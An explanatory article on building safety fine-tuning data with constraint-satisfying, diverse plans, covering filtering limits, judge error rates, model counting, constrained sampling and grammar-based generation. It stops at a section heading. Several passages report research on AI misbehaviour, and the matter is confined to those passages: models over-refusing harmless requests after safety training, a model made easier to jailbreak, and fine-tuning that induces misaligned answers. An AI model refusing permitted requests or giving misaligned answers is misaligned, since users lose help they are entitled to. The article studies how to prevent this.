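# Generating safety fine-tuning data with guaranteed constraint satisfaction and diversity

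## What each example and the whole set must satisfy

Safety fine-tuning further trains a language model on examples of refusal, honesty or harmless behaviour. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text and acquires the knowledge to answer dangerous requests as readily as innocent ones. Each fine-tuning example pairs a request a user might send with the reply the developer wants. Published sets range from a few thousand examples to more than a million, and language models write most of the text in the largest ones.

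A developer generating safety fine-tuning data wants every pair of prompt and reply to follow certain rules. For example, a harmless question should get an answer, and no reply should contain working instructions for a weapon. The whole set should also have a large enough share of harmless questions and cover every major kind of danger. A method can fully meet either the requirements for each pair or those for the whole set without meeting the other.

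### Training on pairs

In supervised fine-tuning the model receives a request x and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired reply y, given x and the tokens before it. The loss for the pair is

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total over all pairs. The tokens of the request contribute no terms of their own. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls this the usual choice for prompt-response data, and notes that the "mask" takes the prompt out of the loss while leaving it in the model's input. So a model can train on thousands of harmful requests without practising how to write them. The requests still matter, because the model learns which replies go with which requests, and it can pick up any feature that separates them, whether or not the developer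 had that feature in mind.

Developers rarely train only on harmful requests paired with refusals. The default mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts and half general ones (instructions, chat, school mathematics). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, has about 2.1 million examples, including 49,373 from the safety collection WildGuardMix and 10,957 from another called CoCoNot.

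Harmlessness sets are broader than refusal sets, since a safe reply need not be a refusal. Honesty sets cover requests that run into limits on what the model knows or can do. CoCoNot includes both harmlessness and honesty prompts. Of the 6,526 CoCoNot prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), 2,596 raise safety concerns, 1,500 treat the model as a human being, 1,092 are incomplete, 1,049 ask for something the system does not support, and 289 have no determinate answer. For most of the prompts in the last four groups, harm is not an issue and a good reply plainly states a limit.

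Safety fine-tuning can increase over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, even when the training data includes many harmless requests with proper answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and replaced the phrases that made them harmful with typed slots such as "illicit substance". The team translated these templates into 43 other languages and refilled the slots with either harmful or innocent terms. Some of the innocent versions were "direct" requests, which a model can safely answer in full, and others were "bounded" requests, where a useful answer must still hold back some details. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of this data and general instructions cut its attack success rate (the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful response) from 15.9% to 1.7% on the paper's multilingual benchmark,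 but over-refusal rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. When the team rechecked a sample of responses, most of the new refusals were partial or hedged. This makes the increase less serious, but it also suggests that "help" and "refuse" are too coarse to describe what a reply should do.

### A small refusal set, and two kinds of constraint

It is easier to state rules about a plan than about finished prose. A plan is a filled-in list of attributes from which a writer, usually a language model, produces one training example. Take a refusal set whose plans have five attributes:

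| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harm domain | weapons, drugs, cyberattack, fraud, harassment, self-harm | 6 |
| User intent | harmful, benign, ambiguous | 3 |
| Form of request | question, instructions, story, role-play, code | 5 |
| Setting | public chatbot, workplace assistant, school tutor | 3 |
| Required response | help, partial help, refusal | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 810 combinations. Many of them make no sense or teach the wrong thing, so the developer adds four rules:

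- If the intent is benign, the response is help.
- If the intent is ambiguous, the response is partial help.
- If the intent is harmful, the response is partial help or refusal.
- If the form is code, the domain is cyberattack or fraud.

A plan is valid if it satisfies all four constraints, as 312 of the 810 plans do. For example, the plan (fraud, benign, code, workplace assistant, help) is valid and could become a request for a script that flags duplicate invoices. Changing "help" to "refusal" makes the plan invalid, because it would train the model to refuse an accountant's benign request.

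Each of these rules is a hard constraint, which every example must satisfy. A soft constraint is a target for the set as a whole. For example, the developer might want at least 30% of the examples to have benign intent, or each domain to supply at least a tenth of them. *CircuitSynth* (2026), which describes a system for generating synthetic data, writes such targets as E[g(z)] ≥ b, where z is a plan, g(z) is 1 if the plan has the feature in question and 0 otherwise, and b is the minimum share. It also observes that standard sampling techniques cannot strictly enforce these targets.

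Soft constraints, such as those on the proportions of different kinds of data, still matter. *Data Advisor* (2024), an early system for generating safety data, tested extreme proportions. A Mistral model trained only on safety examples gave safe replies more than 99% of the time, but its score on a general knowledge test dropped by 16.9%, to below that of the base model before any fine-tuning. When the model was trained only on general instructions, its safety scores fell by 51.5% and 23.0% on two sets of harmful questions. Mixing the two kinds of data avoided both losses.

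### Why filtering one example at a time is not enough

The usual way to enforce rules on generated data is to generate more examples than needed and discard the bad ones. This doesn't ensure diversity, because the filter checks each example separately. Suppose a filter applies the four rules above without error. It would pass every plan in a set of 10,000 identical plans (weapons, harmful, question, public chatbot, refusal), just as it would pass every plan in a set spread evenly over all 312 valid plans. Filtering also can't add missing examples. If the generator never produced a benign question about drugs, the filtered set won't contain one.

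Filtering can also make the proportions worse. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM pipeline that generates a request, keeps it only if a classifier rates it unsafe, then generates a reply and keeps that only if the classifier rates it safe. The first filter is needed because the pipeline writes refusals, and refusals of harmless requests teach over-refusal. But the team noticed that this filter also removed benign requests that resembled malicious ones, which are the requests a model most needs to see with a helpful answer. Although the filter is right to drop each of these pairs, the remaining set has no examples of harmless requests.

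Some flaws are correlations that nobody would notice by reading examples one at a time. Neuwinger and colleagues found that their safety data paired short task requests ("Write…", "Explain…") almost only with refusals. Even if every refusal was correct, a model could learn from them to treat short requests as harmful. They fixed this by generating short harmless requests and answering them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in preference data, where training rewards one reply over another. After training on Dolci, a common open preference set, a fine-tuned model was easier to jailbreak than before.

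A set in which every example passes can still be bad because of what it lacks, as experiments with ordinary data outside safety training show. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 question-answer pairs in which selecting by sex is normal, such as in livestock breeding, and removed the few that a language-model judge rated as misaligned. They fine-tuned four models on the rest, then asked about gender equality among people. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding aligned examples from the affected domain did. They built these sets to provoke the effect, so the results are little evidence of how often it happens by accident. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026)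 found a similar pattern with a benign chat corpus. In one comparison, training induced an average misalignment of 0.12 when a classifier was used to drop rows, against 0.13 with no filtering.

The generator needs information about what the set already contains, because that determines what to add next. In the older Self-Instruct method, a language model reads a few examples from the pool and writes another, but it is "unaware of the overall dataset statistics", in the words of *Data Advisor*, so it continues to overproduce whatever it tends to overproduce. Data Advisor added a loop in which one prompt is used to update a running summary of the safety issues covered so far, another is used to identify a gap (cyberbullying, for instance), and the generator writes the next examples to fill it. Across three 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old, training on the resulting data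 gave safety scores 10.1 and 4.6 points higher on two benchmarks than training on Self-Instruct data.

But that summary is prose written by a language model and contains no exact tally, so it can steer the set towards balance but can't guarantee any particular share. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes a stricter version for instruction-following data. Its targets are requirements a program can test, such as repeating the instruction verbatim while using no comma, and the system generates new examples only for targets in short supply. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to selection, scoring each candidate partly by how much it adds to the examples already chosen.

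### Checkers and judges

A checker is a program that determines exactly whether a plan or a string obeys a formal rule. For example, it can check whether a plan pairs benign intent with help by comparing two fields in a record. The result is the same every time, and nobody who accepts the rule can dispute it.

Whether a response is harmless depends on its meaning, so a developer needs a judge, which is a language model or classifier that estimates whether a text obeys the rule. The judge can be wrong. A program can check a text exactly against a list of banned words, but this tests a different property, since a harmful reply can avoid every word on the list and a harmless one can quote them.

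*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: misunderstanding of the task, vague policy wording, and real differences in values. The study used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misunderstood what they were meant to rate and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright. The expert label was "safe", but the policy had never said whether changing the subject was good enough. Better models should misread less, but someone still has to decide what the policy requires in such cases. Language models also disagree with each other. When five of them labelled replies about drugs and weapons, every pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples.

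Some constraints described as hard cannot be checked by a program. The IBM policy format has a field for content that a reply must never contain, and Baracaldo and colleagues describe its entries as hard constraints. The entries are free text, such as "Encouragement for underage drinking", so only a judge can test a reply against them. Another field gives the type of reply, chosen from a fixed list that includes explicit refusal and partial response. A program can check that this field holds a listed value, but not that the reply a model then writes is of that type.

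Text written from a valid plan can also fail to match that plan. When safety experts reviewed a sample of the multilingual prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues generated, they endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. In the running example, a plan marked benign with the response "help" would have passed every rule, but the finished pair might still teach the model to answer something it should not. The "ambiguous" value is even less reliable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between human annotators (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had misclassified them.

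### Three meanings of "guaranteed"

A generator's output is valid by construction if the generator can produce only valid outputs. For example, a program that draws only from the list of 312 valid plans will never emit an invalid one, and we can prove this before it draws any.

A developer can instead let a generator propose any plan and keep only those that pass an exact checker. The plans kept are just as certain to be valid, but the work spent on the rejected ones is wasted. Here the generator needs only about 2.6 random proposals per valid plan, but the method can become impractical when valid plans are a tiny fraction of all combinations. If a language model makes the proposals, the plans kept will also lean toward the kinds it tends to produce.

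When the rule concerns meaning, neither route is available, and only a statistical bound on the violation rate after a judge has filtered the data is possible. This is a much weaker guarantee, and authors do not always make the difference clear. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates harmful prompts for training safety classifiers. One component "aims at guaranteeing the correctness of the class" of each new text, but it is a language model evaluating another model's output. A different test in the pipeline compares numerical representations of the new text and the original. A program can compute their similarity exactly, but the score does not establish that the label is right.

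The arithmetic of the statistical kind is simple. Suppose 5% of candidates break a rule, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 500 are bad and 50 of them slip through. Of the 9,500 good ones, 9,310 survive. The kept set has 9,360 examples, and 50 ÷ 9,360 is about 0.53%, or 53 bad examples in every 10,000 kept. In general, with violation rate v among candidates, catch rate c and false-rejection rate f, the rate among kept examples is

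v(1 − c) ÷ [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 − f)].

The result depends on an accurate estimate of the catch rate, c. To estimate c, people have to label some candidates, and 300 labelled candidates would contain only about 15 violations. An estimate of 90% from 15 cases has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. If the true catch rate were 75%, the kept set would have a violation rate of 1.3%, more than double the rate at 90%.

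There may not be a single catch rate c. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are much better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, so the violations they miss will tend to cluster in particular domains. A catch rate measured on ordinary test data also may not hold for other kinds of text, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found for replies to adversarial prompts.

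The judge also cannot measure how many violations it missed. If it is consistent, running it again on the kept set would find none. Its raw count is biased even on unfiltered candidates. In the example, it flags 6.4% of them (4.5% rightly and 1.9% wrongly) when the true rate is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct this bias when the error rates are known. Here the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable examples, so the corrected rate is (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 5%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) also allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Their test estimates the judge's rates from a small human-labelled sample, converts the highest tolerable violation rate into a threshold on the share of items the judge flags, and then lowers that threshold to cover the estimation error. This keeps the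 chance of approving a batch that is worse than the tolerance close to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. They designed the test for certifying a model's outputs, but the same reasoning applies to a pool of candidate examples. They caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as developers hope they will be.

A set that has already gone through the judge can be checked more simply by having people read 300 kept examples drawn at random. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of finding no bad example would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the readers make no errors and find no bad examples, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 100 bad examples in a set of 10,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 examples and finding no bad ones. If a set had the 0.53% rate worked out above, a sample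 of 300 would contain no bad examples only about one time in five. Finding exactly one bad example among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The assumption that the readers make no errors matters a lot. In an audit of 1,050 prompt-response pairs for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one human annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and another marked 103. The violation rate is 15% or 10%, depending on which annotator is treated as correct, and a larger sample would not remove the difference.

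## Counting and sampling valid plans from a logical formula

To produce only valid plans, a program needs the rules in a form it can compute with, usually a Boolean formula, which is a statement built from true-or-false variables. For the refusal set, each attribute value gets its own variable, so "weapons", "benign" and "code" are each true or false of a given plan. The five attributes have 20 values in total, so there are 20 variables.

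The four rules become four clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold:

- not benign, or help
- not ambiguous, or partial help
- not harmful, or partial help, or refusal
- not code, or cyberattack, or fraud

"If the intent is benign, the response is help" excludes the same plans as "the intent is not benign, or the response is help". The formula must also give each attribute exactly one value. Otherwise, a plan's intent could be both benign and harmful. Five clauses require each attribute to have at least one value, and 34 more each forbid one pair of values of the same attribute, as in "not benign, or not harmful". A plan is valid if it satisfies all 43 clauses.

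Logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a "model" of that formula, so counting these assignments is called model counting. The term is unrelated to language models. Twenty true-or-false variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments. Only 810 of these give each attribute exactly one value, and 312 of those obey the four rules.

Nobody has to check all 810 to get that number, because the rules divide the attributes into three groups that do not affect one another:

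- Intent and response have 4 permitted pairs: benign with help, ambiguous with partial help, harmful with partial help, and harmful with refusal.
- Domain and form have 26. The four forms other than code go with all six domains, which gives 24, and code goes with only two.
- Setting has 3 values, and no rule mentions it.

So the number of valid plans is 4 × 26 × 3 = 312.

### Equal chances for plans, unequal shares for values

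Uniform sampling gives each valid plan the same probability, 1/312 or about 0.32%. It does not give each attribute value the same share of the set, because some values appear in more valid plans than others:

| Attribute | Expected share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Harm domain | cyberattack and fraud 19.2% each, the other four 15.4% each |
| User intent | harmful 50%, benign 25%, ambiguous 25% |
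| Form of request | code 7.7%, the other four 23.1% each |
| Setting | 33.3% each |
| Required response | partial help 50%, help 25%, refusal 25% |

Half the plans have harmful intent only because that intent has two permitted responses and the others have one each. Suppose the developer adds another response for harmful requests, such as refusing and naming a helpline, to make refusals more varied. Harmful intent then has three of the five permitted pairs, so its share rises to 60% and the benign share falls to 20%. The proportions under uniform sampling depend on how finely someone happened to divide each attribute, which is a poor basis for choosing them.

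Uniform sampling meets the previous section's target of drawing at least 10% of the examples from each domain, but not the target of at least 30% benign intent.

A simple program can list all 312 plans with five nested loops, calculate any share exactly and pick plans at random from the list. The same approach works for millions of plans, but it becomes too slow when there are many attributes. With 30 attributes of four values each, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a program checking a billion a second would need over 36 years. Proposing random plans and discarding the invalid ones is also impractical if only one combination in a billion satisfies the rules.

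Engineers who test chip designs have had this problem for decades. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (Meel, 2014) describes how they usually write constraints on a chip's inputs, simulate the design on random inputs that satisfy them, and compare its behaviour with what they expected. Some of the constraint sets Meel met had around 2¹⁰⁰ solutions, with no simple way to get from one solution to another. Engineers want to sample evenly because they don't know where the bugs are, so every permitted input is as likely as any other to expose one. That reasoning is weaker for safety data, because a developer often knows which plans matter most, such as benign requests that resemble harmful ones, and may want more of them than an even sample would supply.

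### Counting by cutting the plans into cells

A SAT solver is a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a formula, or proves that none exists. No known algorithm does this quickly for every formula, but *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (Meel, Vardi and colleagues, 2015) notes that modern solvers handle practical formulas with up to millions of variables. Counting the solutions is harder than finding one. A machine that could count them exactly would need only one count to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems that includes satisfiability and many others. So for big formulas, researchers usually approximate the count by running a SAT solver many times.

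*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, a tool that does this with random parity constraints. To make a parity constraint, the program flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, then flips once more to decide whether the number of true variables among those included must be odd or even. Suppose the included variables are "benign", "code" and "school tutor", and the number must be odd. Then 134 of the 312 valid plans satisfy the constraint and 178 do not. The plan (fraud, benign, code, workplace assistant, help) makes two of the three variables true, which is an even number, so it does not satisfy the constraint.

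Each extra constraint cuts the plans roughly in half again, so m constraints divide them into 2ᵐ groups, known as cells. If one cell is small enough for the solver to list, its size times 2ᵐ estimates the total. With a tolerance of 0.75, explained below, ApproxMC works like this:

1. The program runs the solver until it has found 55 solutions or there are no more. If there are 54 or fewer, it returns the exact count.
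2. Otherwise it adds one random parity constraint and runs the solver again. If the cell still has more than 54 solutions, or has none, the program draws a fresh set with one more constraint, and so on until the cell has between 1 and 54.
3. It multiplies the number of solutions in that cell by the number of cells.
4. It repeats the whole process and returns the median of the estimates.

In the running example, the program would usually stop at three constraints, which divide the plans into eight cells of about 39 each. If the chosen cell held 41 plans, the estimate would be 41 × 8 = 328.

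Each plan satisfies a random parity constraint with probability one half. For any two different plans, whether one satisfies the constraint is independent of whether the other does. This independence keeps the cells close to equal in size, no matter how the rules cluster the solutions. With three constraints in the example, the standard deviation of a cell's size is about 6 plans.

The guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If N is the true number of solutions and c the number the program returns, then

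Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the estimated count for the running example would fall between 179 and 546 at least 90% of the time. A single pass through steps 1 to 3 gives an estimate in that range with a probability of only about 0.6. The median of many passes is much more reliable because it can be wrong only if about half of them are, and 41 passes were enough for 90% confidence. A tighter tolerance takes more computation because the solver must list larger cells. At ε = 0.1, the limit on cell size rises from 54 to 1,198.

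ApproxMC's estimates were much more accurate in tests than its guarantee requires. Chakraborty and colleagues compared them with exact counts for 95 formulas. With a tolerance of 75%, every estimate was within range, and the overall error was about 4%. They recommend trying an exact counter first with a short time limit, then using ApproxMC if the exact counter runs out of time. This also makes sense for safety plans, because an exact counter may well be able to handle a formula with a few hundred variables.

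Researchers still use and improve the method. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces it to Leslie Valiant's theoretical work on formulas with a single solution. The paper also describes a simpler test, in which the solver reports only whether any solution also satisfies l parity constraints. The answer is yes with at least 96.7% probability if there are at least 32 × 2ˡ solutions, and no with at least 96.7% probability if there are at most 2ˡ/32. The test locates the count only roughly, but each run needs just one yes-or-no answer.

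*Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) calls ApproxMC the state of the art. Its main practical weakness has been the amount of computation needed for high confidence, since a small δ requires many passes. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, reduced that computation by rounding the estimates. On 1,890 test formulas, their version solved 204 more than ApproxMC and ran four times as fast.

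*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves ApproxMC's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Because a program can have bugs even when its algorithm is proven correct, the paper also makes the counter write a certificate on each run, which a separate verified program checks. The checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that produced certificates, within the same time and memory limits as the counter.

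The work revealed several unreported errors, including a bug in the SAT solver's handling of parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits and a possible infinite loop. The team fixed them all, but users had already relied on the tool for years. Even certifying a run requires assuming that the source of random bits is sound.

### From a count to a sample

A program that can count solutions can also sample them. In the running example, it could fill in a plan one attribute at a time, choosing each value in proportion to the number of valid plans consistent with that value and the earlier choices. It picks "code" with probability 24/312, then "fraud" with probability 12/24, "benign" (which forces "help") with probability 3/12, and "workplace assistant" with probability 1/3. The product is 1/312, and every other valid plan has the same probability.

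A program that can sample plans uniformly can also estimate how many there are. It estimates from samples how often "code" is false, then how often "fraud" is true among plans without code, and continues until one plan remains. The product of these fractions estimates the probability of that plan, and the reciprocal of the product estimates the number of plans. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that, for satisfiability and many similar problems, approximate counting and almost-uniform generation reduce to each other in polynomial time. So neither can be much harder than the other. In practice, the errors at each step multiply, so a formula with thousands of variables needs very accurate counts or samples throughout.

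Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, avoided that chain of steps with a sampler called UniGen, which needs only one rough count:

1. The program lists the solutions up to a threshold. If the list is complete, it returns a random member.
2. Otherwise it runs an approximate counter and uses the result to work out a narrow range for the number of parity constraints.
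3. It draws that many random constraints and lists the solutions in the resulting cell.
4. If the size of the cell lies between a lower and an upper limit, it returns a random member of the cell. If not, it tries the next number of constraints in the range, and returns nothing if none of them works.

The limits keep the probabilities close to equal. If a cell of two plans were chosen, each plan in it would have a one-in-two chance of selection, compared with one in 50 for a plan in a cell of 50. When the program returns nothing, the user can run it again.

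Almost-uniform sampling with tolerance ε means that each of the N solutions is sampled with probability between 1/((1 + ε)N) and (1 + ε)/N. UniGen requires ε above 1.71. For 312 plans, this allows probabilities from about 0.12% to 0.87%, so one plan could be about seven times as likely as another. The guarantee does rule out the worst failure, in which whole regions of valid plans almost never appear.

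Here too the measured behaviour was better. Meel and colleagues drew 4 million samples from UniGen and 4 million from an exactly uniform sampler, on a formula with about 16,000 solutions, and could not tell the two distributions apart statistically. This is good evidence about one formula, which was small enough for them to list every solution. Nobody can run the same comparison on the formulas for which people need UniGen.

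These tools scale much further than earlier methods with comparable guarantees. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, an older algorithm that samples exactly uniformly in theory could not handle more than a few tens of variables. Meel and colleagues report that ApproxMC handled formulas with over 400,000 variables, while the exact counter they compared it with handled 13,000. They also report that UniGen handled about half a million. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) puts the limit at up to a million.

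These figures partly reflect how engineers encode their problems, since many variables in a large formula only record consequences of others. In the refusal set, 14 of the 20 variables determine the other six. For example, a plan that is neither benign nor ambiguous must be harmful. Parity constraints over those 14 divide the plans just as well, and each contains about seven variables instead of ten, which helps because long parity constraints are hard to solve. In tests on large formulas, an automatic method for finding such a subset made counting and sampling 100 to 1,000 times faster, with the same guarantees.

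A later version, UniGen2, takes several solutions from each cell instead of one, so the samples are no longer independent. Chip testers accept this because they want good coverage of the permitted inputs, which UniGen2 still provably guarantees. A developer who wants thousands of plans for one training set is in much the same position.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling for each plan

Uniform sampling leaves the refusal set at 25% benign plans. Raising that share means making some plans more likely than others, and a developer needs to know how much less even the sampling will become. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, worked out the exact conditions for this trade-off. The name comes from jazz, because they wanted a program that would vary a melody while obeying the rules of harmony, staying close to the original and not repeating itself too often.

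The problem has three requirements. Every output (here, a plan) must satisfy a hard constraint. Under a soft constraint, the probability of generating a plan with a desired feature must be at least a given value. Each valid plan's probability must also lie between a floor and a ceiling. A floor above zero means that every valid plan can appear, and a low ceiling stops any plan from dominating.

Let N be the number of valid plans, A the number with the wanted feature, s the minimum share for that feature, λ the floor and ρ the ceiling. A suitable distribution exists exactly when all of these hold:

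- λ ≤ 1/N ≤ ρ
- s ≤ ρA
- λ(N − A) ≤ 1 − s

The condition s ≤ ρA holds because each of the A plans has a probability of at most ρ. The last condition requires that every plan without the feature get at least the floor from the remaining probability.

Suppose the developer wants 40% of the sampled plans to be benign. There are 78 benign plans, so the ceiling on each plan's probability must be at least 0.40/78, or about 0.0051, compared with 1/312, or about 0.0032, under uniform sampling. The other 234 plans share the remaining 60%, so the floor can be no higher than 0.60/234, or about 0.0026. A ceiling of 0.004 would allow at most 78 × 0.004 = 31.2% benign plans, which is enough for the 30% target but not for 40%.

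The sampler can be very simple. The program keeps one list of benign plans and one of all the others, picks the benign list with 40% probability and the other with 60%, and draws uniformly from the list it picked. In 10,000 draws, each benign plan would appear about 51 times and each of the others about 26 times, compared with 32 times each under uniform sampling. Reaching 40% therefore means repeating each benign plan about twice as often as each of the others. Fremont and colleagues prove that a two-list sampler like this exists whenever any solution does.

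Their own construction instead sets the coin to give the wanted feature as much probability as the floor and ceiling permit, because their soft constraints have only a lower limit. With a floor of 0.001 and a ceiling of 0.01, it would make 76.6% of the plans benign when the developer had asked for at least 40%. A developer who wants a specific share would need to set the coin by hand.

The guarantee also applies only to probabilities, so a finished set can differ from them by chance. With the coin at exactly 40%, the share of benign plans in a set of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and roughly half of all sets would fall slightly short of 40%. Drawing exactly 4,000 plans from the benign list and 6,000 from the other avoids this.

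The method is harder to apply when the formula is too large to list the plans or count them exactly. Fremont and colleagues then use an almost-uniform sampler without any counts. With probability s, the program draws from the plans that have the feature; otherwise, it draws from all valid plans. The share of plans with the feature exceeds the target because some plans drawn from the full set also have it. In the example, the share would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. The bounds on individual plans also loosen by a known factor that depends on the sampler's tolerance and s.

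Feasibility is much harder to check with several soft constraints at once. Suppose the developer wants at least 60% benign plans and at least 50% refusals. Each target is achievable alone with a ceiling of 0.01, but they can't both be met, because no valid plan is both benign and a refusal and the shares would add up to 110%. In general, feasibility depends on how many plans have each combination of features, and k soft constraints can produce 2ᵏ combinations. Fremont and colleagues know of no simple test for feasibility, and they prove that the problem is as hard as exact model counting even with very simple kinds of rules.

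This difficulty disappears when the plan space is small enough to list. The developer can treat the 312 probabilities as unknowns, write each target as a linear inequality, and pass the inequalities to a standard linear-programming solver, which finds a solution or shows that none exists. If there are many solutions, a natural choice is the one that changes an existing distribution least. CircuitSynth adjusts its proportions this way.

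### Variety over labels, and a limit on cost

A floor and a ceiling on each plan's probability do not ensure variety in the attributes a developer cares about. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) illustrates this with a security robot that can patrol through either of two rooms. The larger room has a million possible paths and the smaller one has a thousand. If the robot picks a path uniformly, nobody can predict the path, but the robot enters the larger room 99.9% of the time, and an intruder only needs to know the room. Similarly, code requests make up only 7.7% of a uniform sample because few valid plans contain them.

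Their extension labels each output and sets a minimum and maximum probability for each label. It also sets separate bounds for outputs within a label and limits the expected cost of an output. In the refusal set, the label could be the form of the request, and each of the five forms would have to make up between 15% and 25% of the plans. The cost could be the time an expert needs to review the finished example, say three minutes for code and one minute for everything else.

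Gittis and colleagues show that a greedy method finds the optimal distribution within the bounds, which here is the one with the lowest expected review time. Within each label, the method gives the highest permitted probability to the outputs that are quickest to review, while leaving enough for the rest to reach their minimum. It then does the same with the labels. In this example, code gets its minimum of 15% and the other forms share 85%, so the expected review time is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3 minutes per example. The problem is solvable if the budget is at least 1.3 minutes and the bounds can accommodate the number of labels and the number of plans under each. If the budget is lower, no distribution meets all the requirements, and the developer has to accept less code or allow more review time.

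Code plans repeat more often as a result. There are only 24 of them, so when they make up 15% of a set of 10,000, each appears about 62 times, compared with 32 under uniform sampling.

The bounds within each label also matter, because without them a sampler could meet every target on form with just five plans, one for each form. For users who don't want to set those bounds by hand, Gittis and colleagues offer the alternative of choosing the most even (highest-entropy) distribution that satisfies the other constraints.

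One test used a delivery robot that had to cross a grid, drop off packages and recharge at one of three stations. With a limit on cost but no labels, the robot always used the same station, because routes through it had lower costs. When each station had to have a probability between 30% and 40%, and the program chose the most even distribution, the routes used all three. The average cost of a route rose from 8.7 to 21.4. Requiring variety over labels can raise the average cost this much when the low-cost outputs all share one label.

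The experiments also show that these methods scale poorly. On a 6-by-6 grid, with around 10 million valid routes, the exact method took over seven hours to build a sampler on a 64-core machine, while an approximate method based on ApproxMC and UniGen took less than half an hour. On a 7-by-7 grid, only the approximate method finished within 24 hours, and on an 8-by-8 grid both ran out of time.

The approximate sampler then needed about 20 seconds for each route, compared with a millisecond or less for the exact one. Drawing 10,000 plans one at a time would take more than two days. Its guarantee also missed the target, which was to give no route a probability above 0.001%. Even at the tightest setting, the proof only ruled out probabilities above 0.1%. Part of the reason is the underlying sampler, since the newer UniGen3 cannot guarantee a multiplicative error smaller than 7.48.

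A label can be any function of the plan, including a pair of attributes such as domain and form. If the labels are the 26 permitted pairs, a floor gives each pair a reasonable chance of appearing. But a developer who only wants every pair to appear at least once can do so with far fewer examples.

### From a valid plan to a sentence

All these guarantees apply only to the plans. A language model still has to write a request and a reply from each plan, and the text may break the rule the plan obeys.

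This affects the proportions as well as the individual examples. Suppose experts reviewed the finished refusal set and discarded every failure, passing 65% of the benign examples and 91% of the rest, the rates that Neuwinger and colleagues found for benign and harmful prompts. If exactly 40% of the plans were benign, only 0.26/(0.26 + 0.546), or about 32%, of the remaining examples would be benign. To finish at 40%, the developer would have to start with about 48% benign plans. Because that correction depends on success rates estimated from a sample, the share in the finished text is also an estimate, even though the share of the plans is exact.

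## Generating text from a grammar

A grammar can carry part of a valid plan's certainty over to the text, because it defines exactly which strings a generator may produce.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting placeholders. Each rule replaces one placeholder with words, other placeholders or both, whatever the text around it (hence "context-free"). Generation starts from a single placeholder and ends when none are left. This small grammar produces harmless requests that sound slightly dangerous, with placeholders in capitals and vertical bars between alternatives:

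- REQUEST → What is phishing? | How do I ACTION ITEM safely?
- ACTION → store | move | label | pack | buy | inspect | transport | clean up | dispose of
- ITEM → bleach | ammonia | acid | pesticide | kerosene | petrol | propane | butane | fireworks | batteries | matches

A derivation is the set of choices that leads to one sentence. For example, choosing the second form of REQUEST, then "store", then "bleach" gives "How do I store bleach safely?" The first form of REQUEST yields one sentence and the second yields 9 × 11 = 99, so the grammar has 100 sentences.

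### Counting derivations

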